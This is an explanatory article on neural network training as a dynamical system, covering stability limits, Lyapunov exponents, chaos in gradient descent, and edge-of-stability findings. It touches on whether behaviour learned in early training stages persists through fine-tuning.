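# Dynamical systems analysis of neural network training and fine-tuning

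## Training described as a dynamical system

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the procedure that sets them. The procedure repeatedly measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on some data (the loss), computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This makes training a dynamical system, which is a state together with a rule that produces the next state. Mathematicians have studied such systems for more than a century, mostly with pendulums, planets and populations in mind, and much of what they know concerns stability. The stability question for training is whether a trained model returns to where it was, drifts, or ends up somewhere else after someone nudges it or trains it further on something else.

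The answer matters to developers of language models because they train in stages and want what the model learns in an early stage to last through later ones. Answering the question requires specifying which rule operates after the nudge and whether "where it was" refers to the weights or to the behaviour.

### The state and the rule

The simplest rule is gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here θ is the list of all weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The rule is called the training map, and the sequence of weight settings it produces is a trajectory. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, studied a small network that sorts irises into three species from four measurements. It has one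 layer of ten units and 83 weights and biases, so its training is a path through 83-dimensional space. A language model's path runs through billions of dimensions. The loss curve reduces that path to one number per step, so much of what happens along the path can be invisible in the curve.

Most practical training uses a rule with a memory. Momentum keeps a running average of past gradients and steps along the average. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps two averages, which *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* (2025) writes out as

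mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ and νₜ = β₂νₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

where g is the gradient and the square applies to each entry separately. Adam then divides the first average by the square root of the second. Two runs can therefore hold identical weights and still take different next steps, because their averages differ. The weights alone do not fix the future, so the state has to include the memory: about twice as many numbers as there are weights for momentum, and three times as many for Adam. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) accordingly treats weights and momentum together as a single point in one larger space.

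The memory also affects stability. By the formula in that paper, momentum with β = 0.9 stays stable at up to 19 times the curvature that plain gradient descent can handle at the same learning rate. According to *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Adam's second average acts as a feedback that shrinks the steps when they overshoot, because overshooting makes the gradients grow and the average grows with them. People who download a finished model usually get the weights without the averages, so fine-tuning starts a new trajectory from the old weights instead of continuing the old one.

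A fixed point is a state that the training map leaves unchanged. For gradient descent, these are the weight settings where the gradient is zero, which include minima of the loss but also saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Danovski and colleagues use the standard classification, in which a fixed point is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near and converge to it, neutrally stable if they stay near without converging, and unstable otherwise.

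An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories move towards and then stay in, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. In *On the weight dynamics of learning networks*, Sharafi, Martin and Hallerberg (2024) trained a nine-parameter network from 4,000 random starts. With ReLU, a common activation function, the final losses clustered around three values, which they interpreted as three attractors, each a local minimum of the loss. This interpretation is plausible but a little loose, since quite different weights can give the same loss. Machine-learning papers also use "basin" for a loss basin, a low-loss region in which the loss does not rise along the straight line between any two points. This property describes the shape of the loss and does not by itself determine where trajectories go.

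### What one step does to a small displacement

Take two copies of a network whose weights differ by a small displacement δ, and let each take one step of gradient descent on the same data. The gradients at the two points differ by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature in every direction. Subtracting one update from the other gives

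δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ)δₜ

where I is the identity matrix. Along a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh. Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf, in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, derive this update for training and also a version with momentum, in which the next displacement depends on all the earlier ones, with weights that fade over time.

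Consider a model with one weight, w, and loss 5w², which has its minimum at zero and a curvature of 10 everywhere. Each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − 10η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.15, the multiplier is −0.5, so a nudge to w = 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125, and after ten steps less than 0.001 of it remains. At a learning rate of 0.21, the multiplier is −1.1, so the same nudge becomes −1.1, then 1.21, then −1.33, and its size grows to 2.6 after ten steps and 117 after fifty. The loss is the same in both cases, but at 0.21 each step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it began. The boundary between shrinking and growing is a learning rate of 0.2, where the curvature equals 2/η.

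Real networks have many directions, each with its own curvature, and one learning rate has to serve them all.

| Curvature h | Multiplier at η = 0.15 | Size of a unit nudge after 10 steps | Multiplier at η = 0.21 | Size of a unit nudge after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.5 | 0.001 | −1.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.15 | 4.0 | 1.21 | 6.7 |

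Zero curvature matters most for what follows. A direction along which the loss is flat is called neutral, because nothing pushes the weights back after a small displacement. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain that when a network has more weights than the training data impose equations, every solution that fits the data exactly has neutral directions. These solutions form a continuous surface, which can attract trajectories from either side even though no single point on it attracts the neighbouring solutions. Where the curvature is negative, the network sits on a ridge, and displacements grow at any learning rate, without overshooting.

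Curvature changes as the weights move, so following a displacement for n steps means multiplying n different matrices:

δₙ ≈ (I − ηHₙ₋₁) ⋯ (I − ηH₁)(I − ηH₀)δ₀

The largest Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average growth rate of this product, the limit of (1/n) ln‖product‖ as n goes to infinity. In the one-weight example it is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 per step at the lower learning rate and ln 1.1 ≈ +0.10 at the higher. A positive exponent means that nearby trajectories separate exponentially, which many authors treat as the mark of chaos. Strictly, chaos also requires the trajectories to remain in a bounded region, as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge. The example at 0.21 has a positive exponent but is not chaotic, because its trajectories grow without bound.

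A displacement along a neutral direction never shrinks, so at a solution with such directions the largest exponent cannot fall below zero, however strongly displacements in other directions shrink. Chemnitz and colleagues therefore compute the exponent only for displacements perpendicular to the surface of solutions.

### Where training departs from the textbook

A textbook system applies one fixed rule for ever. Training does neither.

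Large-scale training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient on a small random sample of the data, called a batch. Each possible batch defines a separate map, and a run applies these maps in random order. A minimum of the average loss is generally no longer a fixed point, because individual batches can still have nonzero gradients there. Only weights that fit every example exactly, so that every batch's gradient is zero, remain fixed.

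Random batches can also destabilize a minimum that is stable under full-batch training. Suppose that the one-weight loss above is the average over two equally likely batches with curvatures 2 and 18, both with their minimum at zero. The average curvature is still 10, so full-batch training at a learning rate of 0.15 halves the size of a displacement at every step. With single batches, the multipliers are 0.7 and −1.7. One step on each batch multiplies the size of the displacement by 1.19, so the exponent is about +0.09 per step and the minimum is unstable. The average of the multipliers is −0.5, which would wrongly suggest stability, so the exponent is defined through a product instead. A theorem of Furstenberg and Kesten guarantees that the long-run rate exists for random products of this kind and is the same for almost every order of the batches.

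Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that training is a non-autonomous system, one whose rule depends on time, because the learning rate, the data and Adam's rescaling all vary over a run. A fixed point of the map at step 1,000 need not be one at step 2,000. Even where the loss function stays the same, the learning rate usually falls towards zero at the end of a run, which drives every multiplier towards 1. With curvature 10 and a learning rate of 0.001, a nudge keeps 99% of its size after one step. A network late in its schedule can therefore look neutral in all directions merely because the learning rate is small.

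The Lyapunov exponent is defined as a limit over infinitely many steps, but training runs are finite, so researchers measure a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the same growth rate over a limited number of steps. For a single step, Herrmann and colleagues show that a direction expands if its curvature is negative or exceeds 2/η. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, measured the exponent over a longer window without using the Hessian. They made slightly perturbed copies of a network that classifies handwritten digits, trained all of them at a very large learning rate, and tracked the distances between them. The distances grew exponentially for about 30 epochs (passes through the training data), then levelled off because the copies were about as far apart as the space of trajectories allows. The rate of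 this exponential growth gives the exponent.

The sign of the exponent can depend on the window of steps over which it is measured. Suppose a trajectory crosses a ridge of curvature −1 for 20 steps and then spends 100 steps in a bowl of curvature 10, at a learning rate of 0.15. Over the first 20 steps, the exponent is +0.14 and a small difference between two copies of the run grows sixteenfold. Over all 120 steps, the exponent is −0.55 and the difference has vanished. Measuring only the first 20 steps reveals a sensitive early phase, which is useful to know, but not where the two copies end up.

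### Other processes that share the vocabulary

Researchers use attractors and Lyapunov exponents to describe different processes in neural networks, and results about one process do not carry over to another. Chemnitz and colleagues distinguish dynamics on a network, where signals pass through fixed weights, from dynamics of a network, where the weights change. Farid adds text generation and describes three clocks, which count layers, training steps and generated tokens (words or pieces of words).

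In the first kind of dynamics, the state is a signal transformed by successive layers or, in a recurrent network, by successive time steps. With the weights held fixed, a Lyapunov exponent describes how a small change in the input grows on its way to the output. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023) reports that ridges of large positive exponents divide the input space into regions that the network assigns to different classes.

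During generation, the state is the text. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which trained models paraphrased a passage, then paraphrased the result, for 15 rounds. The wording settled into a small set of recurring versions, despite the vast number of possible paraphrases. However, *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) warns that claims about basins are more fragile for such loops than for systems whose transition rule is directly specified. The weights also stay fixed during generation, so a verbal loop is no evidence that a model's weights would return to an earlier state after fine-tuning. Generated text does affect weights when developers train a model on it.

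The stability of training concerns the middle clock, the one that counts updates to the weights.

### Stages of training, and what counts as a value

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning usually keeps the same kind of loss but replaces the text with a much smaller set of prompts and example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training data therefore depend on the current weights, a feedback that the other two stages normally lack. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of trainable parameters in either kind of fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains small corrections to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096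 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. Removing the corrections restores the original model exactly.

Each stage of training has a new loss and therefore a new training map, so stability under pretraining means only that the weights would return to the fixed point after a small perturbation if pretraining resumed. If the single weight that settled at zero under the loss 5w² is then fine-tuned on the loss 5(w − 1)², it moves to 1, because zero is not a fixed point of the new map. This would happen however steep the first loss was, because a loss stops changing the weight once training on it ends.

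If the model has a second weight that doesn't affect the fine-tuning loss, that weight keeps its pretrained value indefinitely. Something learned early can therefore survive a later stage because that stage never changed it. This is much weaker protection than a restoring force, because if a third stage moves the weight, nothing will bring it back.

In experiments on this subject, a model's values are behavioural dispositions that a test can score, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests or how closely its answers follow a written specification. This definition leaves open whether anything deeper lies behind the score, but it does make values a function of the weights, and a function can give the same output for different inputs. For example, renumbering the ten middle units of the iris network gives over 3.6 million different weight settings that all compute the same function.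 Danovski and colleagues perturbed that network's initial weights by at most one part in a hundred million and trained the copies at a small learning rate. The copies tended to move apart in weight space while their loss curves coincided.

The same researchers also set individual weights of the trained network to zero, one at a time. Many of these changes barely affected the loss, but a few affected it greatly. The total distance the weights have moved is therefore a poor guide to how much the behaviour has changed. An unchanged loss does not show that behaviour is unchanged either, because weights can move in a direction that keeps the fine-tuning loss constant but lowers the refusal rate on prompts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

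## What theory proves about which solutions training can settle in

The cleanest theorems about training assume infinitely small steps. In this limit, which theorists call gradient flow, the weights move continuously downhill with velocity dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), and the chain rule gives the rate at which the loss changes:

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −‖∇L‖²

The right-hand side is negative everywhere except at fixed points, so the loss keeps falling until the weights stop moving. A trajectory cannot return to a point it has left, because the loss there is higher than its current loss. This rules out cycles. It also rules out chaos, which requires trajectories that keep returning close to earlier points. Two neighbouring trajectories can still separate on either side of a ridge, but the loss still falls along each one. Every strict local minimum, meaning one where the loss curves upwards in all directions,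 is stable under gradient flow, however steep it is.

Real training takes finite steps. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds some number K, a standard inequality, the descent lemma, bounds the loss after one step of gradient descent:

L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ) − η(1 − ηK/2)‖∇L(θₜ)‖²

If the curvature of the loss never exceeds K, the loss still falls at every step as long as the learning rate η is below 2/K, and cycles remain impossible. But for most networks with more than one layer, no such K exists, because the curvature grows without limit as the weights grow.

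### The limit on sharpness

What finite steps always impose is a limit at each minimum. The Hessian is symmetric, so any small displacement from the minimum splits into perpendicular components, each with its own curvature h. Each step multiplies such a component by 1 − ηh, so it shrinks to zero only if

−1 < 1 − ηh < 1, or equivalently 0 < h < 2/η

Every component of the displacement from the minimum has to shrink, so stability depends on the one with the largest curvature. That curvature is the sharpness, and a strict minimum is stable if its sharpness is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, for example, gradient descent cannot settle in a minimum with a sharpness above 200.

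This derivation replaces the loss with its quadratic approximation. Chemnitz and colleagues show what still holds without that approximation. Below the limit of 2/η, all starting points close enough to the minimum converge to it. Above the limit, the starting points that stay nearby and converge have zero volume, so a random start has zero probability of being one of them. A trajectory could also start far away and land exactly on the minimum, but for generic losses the starting points that do so also have zero volume. At exactly 2/η, convergence depends on higher-order terms that the quadratic approximation omits.

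The limit sets a maximum learning rate for each minimum, so a given learning rate rules out minima that are too sharp. In real networks, the measured sharpness is often close to the maximum that the learning rate allows.

### A loss with two wells

The limit marks where a minimum stops attracting runs but leaves open what the runs do instead. The best-understood example has a single weight and the double-well loss V(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2. This loss has minima at −1 and +1 and a ridge between them at 0. Gradient descent becomes the map

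w → w − η(w³ − w)

*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) derives exact results for gradient descent on the one-parameter loss (w² − 1)²/4, which has minima at w = ±1. A minimum is stable when the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature there. The curvature of this loss is 3w² − 1, which equals 2 at both minima, so both are stable for learning rates below 1.

Even in this stable range, finite steps can change which minimum a run reaches. From w = 2, gradient flow converges to +1. Gradient descent at η = 0.5 computes a gradient of 6, takes a step of −3 and lands on −1, where it stays. A step crosses the ridge whenever w² exceeds 1 + 1/η.

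The loss can rise during a run that still converges. Hofmann shows that this cannot happen for learning rates η up to 2(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.828. At η = 0.9, a run that starts at 1.27 moves to 0.57 on its first step, which raises the loss from 0.094 to 0.114 above its minimum, and the run then converges.

Above η = 1 the minima lose their stability, and a run settles into alternating between two points on either side of a minimum:

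w± = ½(√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η))

At η = 1.1 these points are 1.116 and 0.815. Their curvatures are 2.74 and 0.99, so only the first exceeds the limit of 2/η ≈ 1.82. A small displacement roughly doubles at the sharper point and shrinks to 9% of its size at the flatter one, which leaves 18% of it after a full cycle. The cycle is therefore stable, even though the sharper point alone would be unstable. Hofmann proves that the multiplier over the cycle is 9 − 2(1 + η)², which reaches −1 at η = √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236.

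There the two-point cycle gives way to a four-point cycle, then to cycles of 8, 16 and so on, at increasing learning rates that converge to about 1.302. Above that value, training is chaotic except in windows of learning rates where runs settle into cycles again.

A chaotic run does not yet leave its well. Setting the derivative of the map to zero gives the highest point that a run bouncing around +1 can reach, 2(1 + η)^(3/2) / (3√(3η)). To cross the ridge, the run would have to exceed √(1 + 1/η). The two expressions are equal at η = 3√3/2 − 1 ≈ 1.598. At η = 1.5, a run in the right-hand well stays between 0.23 and 1.24, below the 1.29 it would have to exceed to cross. For η between 1.302 and 1.598, then, a chaotic run's position after a hundred steps may be unpredictable, but it will certainly be in the same well.

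At η = 2 the long-run behaviour can be described exactly. Writing w = √2 cos φ turns the map into w → −√2 cos 3φ, so each step triples the angle, up to a change of sign. Differences in the angle also triple, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 per step. A difference of one part in a million grows to the size of the whole range in about 13 steps.

| Learning rate | What a typical run does in the long run | Which well |
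|---|---|---|
| Below 0.828 | Converges, with the loss falling at every step | Stays in one |
| 0.828 to 1 | Converges, but the loss may rise on the way | Stays in one |
| 1 to 1.236 | Alternates between two points | Stays in one |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | Cycles through 4, 8, 16 or more points | Stays in one |
| 1.302 to 1.598 | Moves chaotically, except in periodic windows | Stays in one |
| 1.598 to 2 | Moves chaotically, except in periodic windows | Can keep crossing |
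| Above 2 | Diverges | None |

Jiménez-González and colleagues iterated the map numerically from random starts and found the same cascade, as well as learning rates at which the exponent is positive.

The one-weight map also governs some actual networks. *From Stability to Chaos* (Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) studies two-layer networks that square the activity of their hidden units and have a fixed output layer. If the training inputs are orthogonal, training reduces to a cubic map, which is the double-well map rewritten in terms of η(w² − 1). The paper proves a global theorem that covers almost every starting point in the bounded range and includes convergence at exactly η = 1 and divergence above 2. Its simulations showed similar phases when the inputs were not orthogonal. In these networks w and −w give the same output, so crossing between the wells would not change the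 network's behaviour.

Li and Yorke's definition of chaos requires cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points whose trajectories repeatedly approach each other and separate. That set can have zero volume. By the same theorem, if the map also has a stable cycle, almost every run ends up in it, even if the map is chaotic by this definition. A proof of Li–Yorke chaos is therefore weaker evidence about typical training runs than a positive Lyapunov exponent measured along such a run.

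### Deterministic descent that looks random

In the double well, chaos occurs only when the learning rate is so large that the minima are unstable. Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, found that chaos can occur at smaller learning rates when the loss has a smooth overall shape covered in tiny ripples. In one of their examples, the smooth part is w⁴/4 and the ripple is ε sin(w/ε), with ε = 10⁻⁶. The ripple is far too shallow to see on a plot of the loss, but its slope, cos(w/ε), swings between −1 and 1.

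At a learning rate of 0.1, each step passes over thousands of ripples, and where it lands within a ripple is practically unpredictable. The slope of the ripple therefore acts as a random kick, even though the algorithm is deterministic. In Kong and Tao's formula, the Lyapunov exponent is approximately ln(η/ε) plus a constant that depends on the shape of the ripple. Here it is about 10.8 per step, so a small enough difference between two paths grows about 50,000-fold in one step.

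Such a run never converges to a point, but the fraction of time that it spends in each region does converge. The limit is close to a Gibbs distribution, the formula physicists use for a particle in a warm landscape, with density proportional to

exp(−2L₀(w) / (ησ²))

where L₀ is the smooth part of the loss and σ² is the variance of the ripple's slope. Here the density is proportional to exp(−10w⁴), which keeps the run mostly within about 0.6 of the minimum. The learning rate acts as a temperature, so lowering it concentrates the run near the bottom.

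Here too, chaos and escape from a well begin at different learning rates. As the rate rises, period doubling leads to chaos within a single ripple, and the run spreads into neighbouring ripples only at a somewhat higher rate. Large wells in the smooth part can still confine the run, in which case its long-run distribution depends on where it started.

The proofs need fairly strong assumptions. The proof of chaos applies to one dimension, and the proof of the near-Gibbs limit needs the smooth part of the loss to be strongly convex, which w⁴/4 is not. The step that links the deterministic run to its random counterpart assumes that a spread-out long-run distribution exists, and Kong and Tao give counterexamples where it doesn't. They also saw similar behaviour in a small network that predicts aircraft wing noise. With full-batch training, the network settled at a local minimum at a learning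 rate of 0.0005 and kept fluctuating at 0.02. This is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the network's loss has the ripples the theory requires.

### Surfaces of minima and neutral directions

The theory so far concerns isolated minima, but when a network has more weights than equations to satisfy, its exact solutions form a surface. Fitting N training examples with q outputs each imposes qN equations, so the surface for a network with D weights has D − qN dimensions for almost every dataset that the network can fit. The iris network has 83 weights but 360 equations (120 training flowers with three outputs each), so it isn't guaranteed to have a surface of exact solutions.

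Symmetries create flat directions in the loss regardless of the number of parameters. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights into a hidden unit, including its bias, by any positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged.

The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Its only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 is a perfect solution. The curvature of the loss at such a point is w₁² + w₂² across the curve and zero along it. The Lyapunov exponent along the curve is also zero, whatever the learning rate.

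Training has probability zero of converging to any one chosen point on a surface of solutions, so Chemnitz and colleagues redefine a solution as stable if training has a positive probability of converging to a point on the surface arbitrarily close to it. The condition for stability is again a sharpness below 2/η, but sharpness is now measured only in directions perpendicular to the surface.

Different parts of the same surface can therefore differ in stability. In the two-weight network, the solution (1, 1) has a sharpness of 2 and the solution (2.5, 0.4) has a sharpness of 6.41. At a learning rate of 0.3, the stability limit is 6.67, so both are stable. At 0.5, the limit is 4, so only (1, 1) is stable. If a run has settled at (2.5, 0.4) and training resumes on the same data at a learning rate of 0.5 after a nudge to (2.5, 0.41), the error changes sign and roughly doubles with each of the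 first few steps. The weights swing across the origin and end near (−1, −1), where the network computes the same function as before with different weights. Raising the learning rate can thus move a trained network away from its solution even when the data stay the same. This is relevant when fine-tuning follows a pretraining run whose learning rate had decayed almost to zero.

Training ends near a point where the two weights have equal size because finite steps shrink the imbalance w₁² − w₂². Under gradient flow, the imbalance never changes, so an unbalanced start leads to an unbalanced solution. A finite step multiplies it by 1 − η²e², where e is the current error. Hofmann shows how oscillations of the error shrink the imbalance in this way and push the weights towards flatter, more balanced solutions. Once the error reaches zero, the shrinking stops and the direction is neutral again. Random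 noise in the training targets keeps the error from staying at zero, and the balanced solutions then attract the weights even at learning rates below the stability limit. The weights can therefore drift slowly along a direction with an exponent of zero, and the linear theory misses this drift.

Weight decay removes neutrality more directly. It adds a penalty (γ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, which raises every curvature by γ, so a weight that has no effect on the original loss now has a multiplier of 1 − ηγ. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, gradient descent halves such a weight in about 6,900 steps. Because weight decay pulls weights towards zero, it gradually erases anything useful that pretraining stored in a weight that doesn't affect the fine-tuning loss. Pulling weights back to their pretrained values would require a penalty on the distance from those values.

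### Three meanings of stability for random batches

For stochastic gradient descent, the theory is clearest for interpolating solutions, the weight settings that fit every training example exactly. Even for these solutions, "stable" can reasonably be defined in more than one way.

Take a single weight and suppose that half of the training examples have curvature 26 and the other half have curvature 6, all with their minimum at the same point. The average curvature is 16, so full-batch training is stable up to a learning rate of 0.125. With single examples at a rate of 0.1, each step multiplies a displacement by −1.6 or 0.4 with equal probability. Three ways of averaging give three answers:

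- The mean square of the displacement changes by a factor of (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36 per step, so it grows without limit.
- The mean size changes by a factor of (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1, so it stays the same.
- The Lyapunov exponent is (ln 1.6 + ln 0.4)/2 ≈ −0.22, so a typical run shrinks by about 20% per step.

All three are correct. After 50 steps, more than 99% of runs have a smaller displacement than at the start, and the typical displacement has shrunk to about a hundred-thousandth of its original size. But the mean square displacement has grown by a factor of nearly five million. Over 90% of it comes from runs that draw the sharper kind of example at least 45 times out of 50, which happens in fewer than three runs in a billion.

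Most of the literature uses mean-square stability. Wu and colleagues analysed it in 2018, and Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived the exact threshold for interpolating solutions. In general it involves very large matrices, but with one weight it reduces to

η < 2h̄ / (h̄² + p · Var(h))

where h̄ is the average curvature, Var(h) is its variance across examples, and p is approximately one over the batch size when the dataset is large. In the example the limit is 0.090 for single examples and 0.120 for batches of ten, against 0.125 for the full dataset. Larger batches never lower the threshold. Mulayoff and Michaeli also prove that, as far as this threshold is concerned, a batch of size B is equivalent to taking a full-batch step most of the time and a single-example step with probability p. They conclude that even moderate batches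 bring the limit close to 2/η, although more slowly where the curvature varies a lot between examples.

In *Stochastic learning flow*, Schmid and Murray (2026) study where training can settle using equations for the mean and spread of the weights over many runs. In a direction with curvature h, gradient steps reduce the variance in proportion to 2h, while overshooting increases it in proportion to ηh², where η is the learning rate. The two effects balance at h = 2/η. Above this limit the variance grows, so training cannot settle. If the curvature fluctuates between batches, the average of h² exceeds the square of the average, which increases the overshoot and lowers the limit on average curvature. The common approximation of stochastic gradient descent as gradient flow plus random diffusion omits the overshoot term, so it has no such limit.

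Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue for stability in probability, under which the chance of finding the run more than any given distance away falls to zero. In one direction they prove that this holds exactly when

E[ln|1 − ηh|] < 0

which is the condition that the Lyapunov exponent is negative. They study saddle points at which every batch has zero gradient in the possible escape directions, so that no noise pushes the weights off. Suppose that half of the batches have curvature 10 and the other half −11 at such a point. The average is −0.5, so full-batch descent moves away. With random batches at a learning rate of 0.05, the multipliers are 0.5 and 1.55, their product is below 1, and typical runs converge to the saddle. Training can therefore settle at a point that is not a minimum of the loss. Symmetries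 between units produce many saddles of this kind, where the network effectively uses fewer units than it has. Weight decay adds its γ to h in the condition, which at small learning rates makes these saddles more attractive. Mean-square stability cannot detect any of this, since Ziyin and colleagues show that saddles are always unstable in that sense except from a set of starts with zero volume.

Yet a negative exponent can also be misleading. In the example with curvatures 26 and 6, the exponent stays negative up to a learning rate of 0.205, well beyond the point at which full-batch descent becomes unstable. With curvatures of 2 and 18, it is negative below 0.131, positive up to 0.425, and negative again up to 0.556. Mulayoff and Michaeli mention such disjoint intervals as a peculiarity of stability in probability. At a rate of 0.5, the flatter examples reduce any displacement to zero in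 one step, and the sharper ones multiply it by −8. In theory, convergence is certain because a flatter example will eventually come up. But five sharper examples in a row magnify the displacement more than 32,000-fold, and in a real network the weights could by then be in a region with entirely different curvature.

Which notion is better depends on how far from the solution the linear approximation holds. If it holds over a wide region, the exponent describes what nearly all runs do. If it holds only very close to the solution, rare excursions can make a run leave permanently, and the mean square gives a useful warning. The example at 0.1 lies in between. The mean size of its displacement is constant, so a classical inequality for such processes implies that the displacement ever grows tenfold in at most one run in ten.

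### The theorem of Chemnitz and Engel

The calculations with random multipliers all use the linear approximation. Dennis Chemnitz and Maximilian Engel proved a result about the actual nonlinear training map, for networks with a whole surface of interpolating solutions, which Chemnitz and colleagues restate. For a solution θ* on the surface, let λ(θ*) be the Lyapunov exponent of displacements perpendicular to the surface. For generic solutions, the theorem is:

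- if λ(θ*) < 0, then θ* is locally stable;
- if λ(θ*) > 0, then θ* is not locally stable.

A solution θ* is "locally stable" if there is a set of nearby starting points, with positive volume, from which stochastic gradient descent has a positive probability of staying in the neighbourhood forever and converging to a solution close to θ*. The case λ = 0 remains open. "Generic" excludes, among others, solutions where a single step on some batch completely removes a displacement, and solutions where the steps on all batches preserve the same few directions.

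The proof is much harder for random batches than for full-batch training, where the map is fixed and a single neighbourhood works for every run. With random batches, the safe distance depends on which batches are drawn, because an unlucky early sequence can carry the weights out of the region where the linear approximation holds. The theorem therefore guarantees a positive probability rather than certainty. A solution can be locally stable in this sense even if a substantial share of nearby runs leave it.

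The exponent also doesn't guarantee stability along the surface. Mulayoff and Michaeli show that, in the linear approximation at an interpolating solution, training never changes the component of the weights along the flat directions, regardless of which batches are sampled. At minima that don't fit every example, the weights can move randomly along these directions.

### Which minimum a run reaches

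Apart from the global theorem for the cubic map, these results are local. They can show whether a candidate solution is stable, but not whether any run reaches it. A stable solution may have a tiny basin of attraction, and a network may have an enormous number of stable solutions that behave differently on new inputs. In the double well, both minima give the same result on every stability test, and a run from w = 2 ends at −1 only because of its starting point and learning rate.

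Theory proves only that the 2/η limit excludes sharp solutions. The argument that large learning rates therefore produce better networks also assumes that the limit steers training towards flat solutions and that flat solutions generalize well. Chemnitz and colleagues describe the link between flatness and generalization as heuristic, and Kong and Tao point out that researchers dispute whether sharp minima generalize worse. The ReLU symmetry is one reason for doubt, since rescaling a unit can change a network's sharpness without changing its function.

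Language model training also departs from the assumptions of Chemnitz and Engel's theorem, which covers plain stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate and solutions with zero loss. Language models usually train with Adam and a changing learning rate. Their usual loss, cross-entropy, reaches zero only if the model assigns probability 1 to every next token in the data, which would take infinitely large weights. It cannot reach zero at all if the same context is followed by different tokens in different documents. In that case, no setting of the weights is a fixed point for every batch, and at a constant learning rate theory can at best give a long-run distribution of the weights around a minimum. Mulayoff and Michaeli calculate the spread of this distribution near minima where every example's loss curves upwards or is flat, and find that the distribution narrows as the learning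 rate falls.

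## Curvature measured during training: the edge of stability

The 2/η limit rules out minima that are too sharp, but it allows minima with sharpness far below it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness throughout training and found that it usually rises to the limit and stays there.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of 200 units each, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used full batches, so the updates contained no randomness. At a learning rate of 2/600, the stability limit on sharpness is 600. With a squared-error loss, the sharpness dipped briefly, then rose for the rest of training, and was still below 600 when the network had learned 99% of the images. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

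At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200, and the sharpness reached it partway through the run. The weights then began to swing from side to side along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, as the linear approximation predicts. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, but about 215 steps after the crossing, the loss spiked. It then resumed falling, with frequent small rises, and the sharpness hovered at or just above 200, whereas the linear approximation predicts that the run would diverge. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

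In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness, which had been level at about 200, immediately began to rise and levelled off again near 300. The learning rate, not a lack of sharper regions, had therefore caused the first plateau. Sharpness can also approach the limit from above. Lewkowycz and colleagues found in 2020 that a network whose sharpness exceeds 2/η at the start sometimes jumps to a flatter region instead of diverging.

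The pattern held for eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, with both squared-error and cross-entropy loss. It also held for a Transformer (the architecture behind current language models) trained on WikiText-2, a small language-modelling dataset. The effect was largest for standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10. Training one of these, a VGG network, with a close approximation to gradient flow raised its sharpness from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay under the limit throughout training, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, it finished in 329 steps.

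With cross-entropy loss, however, the sharpness usually falls at the end of training, because the loss flattens out once the network's predictions become very confident. Progressive sharpening is also weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. Cohen and colleagues did not know why progressive sharpening happens.

### How the oscillation lowers the sharpness

Consider a loss with two weights, x and s:

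L(x, s) = ½sx² − as

Here a is a positive constant. The loss describes a valley in which x is the position across the valley and s is the curvature of its walls. The floor slopes downwards towards larger s, where the valley is narrower. One step of gradient descent gives

x → (1 − ηs)x

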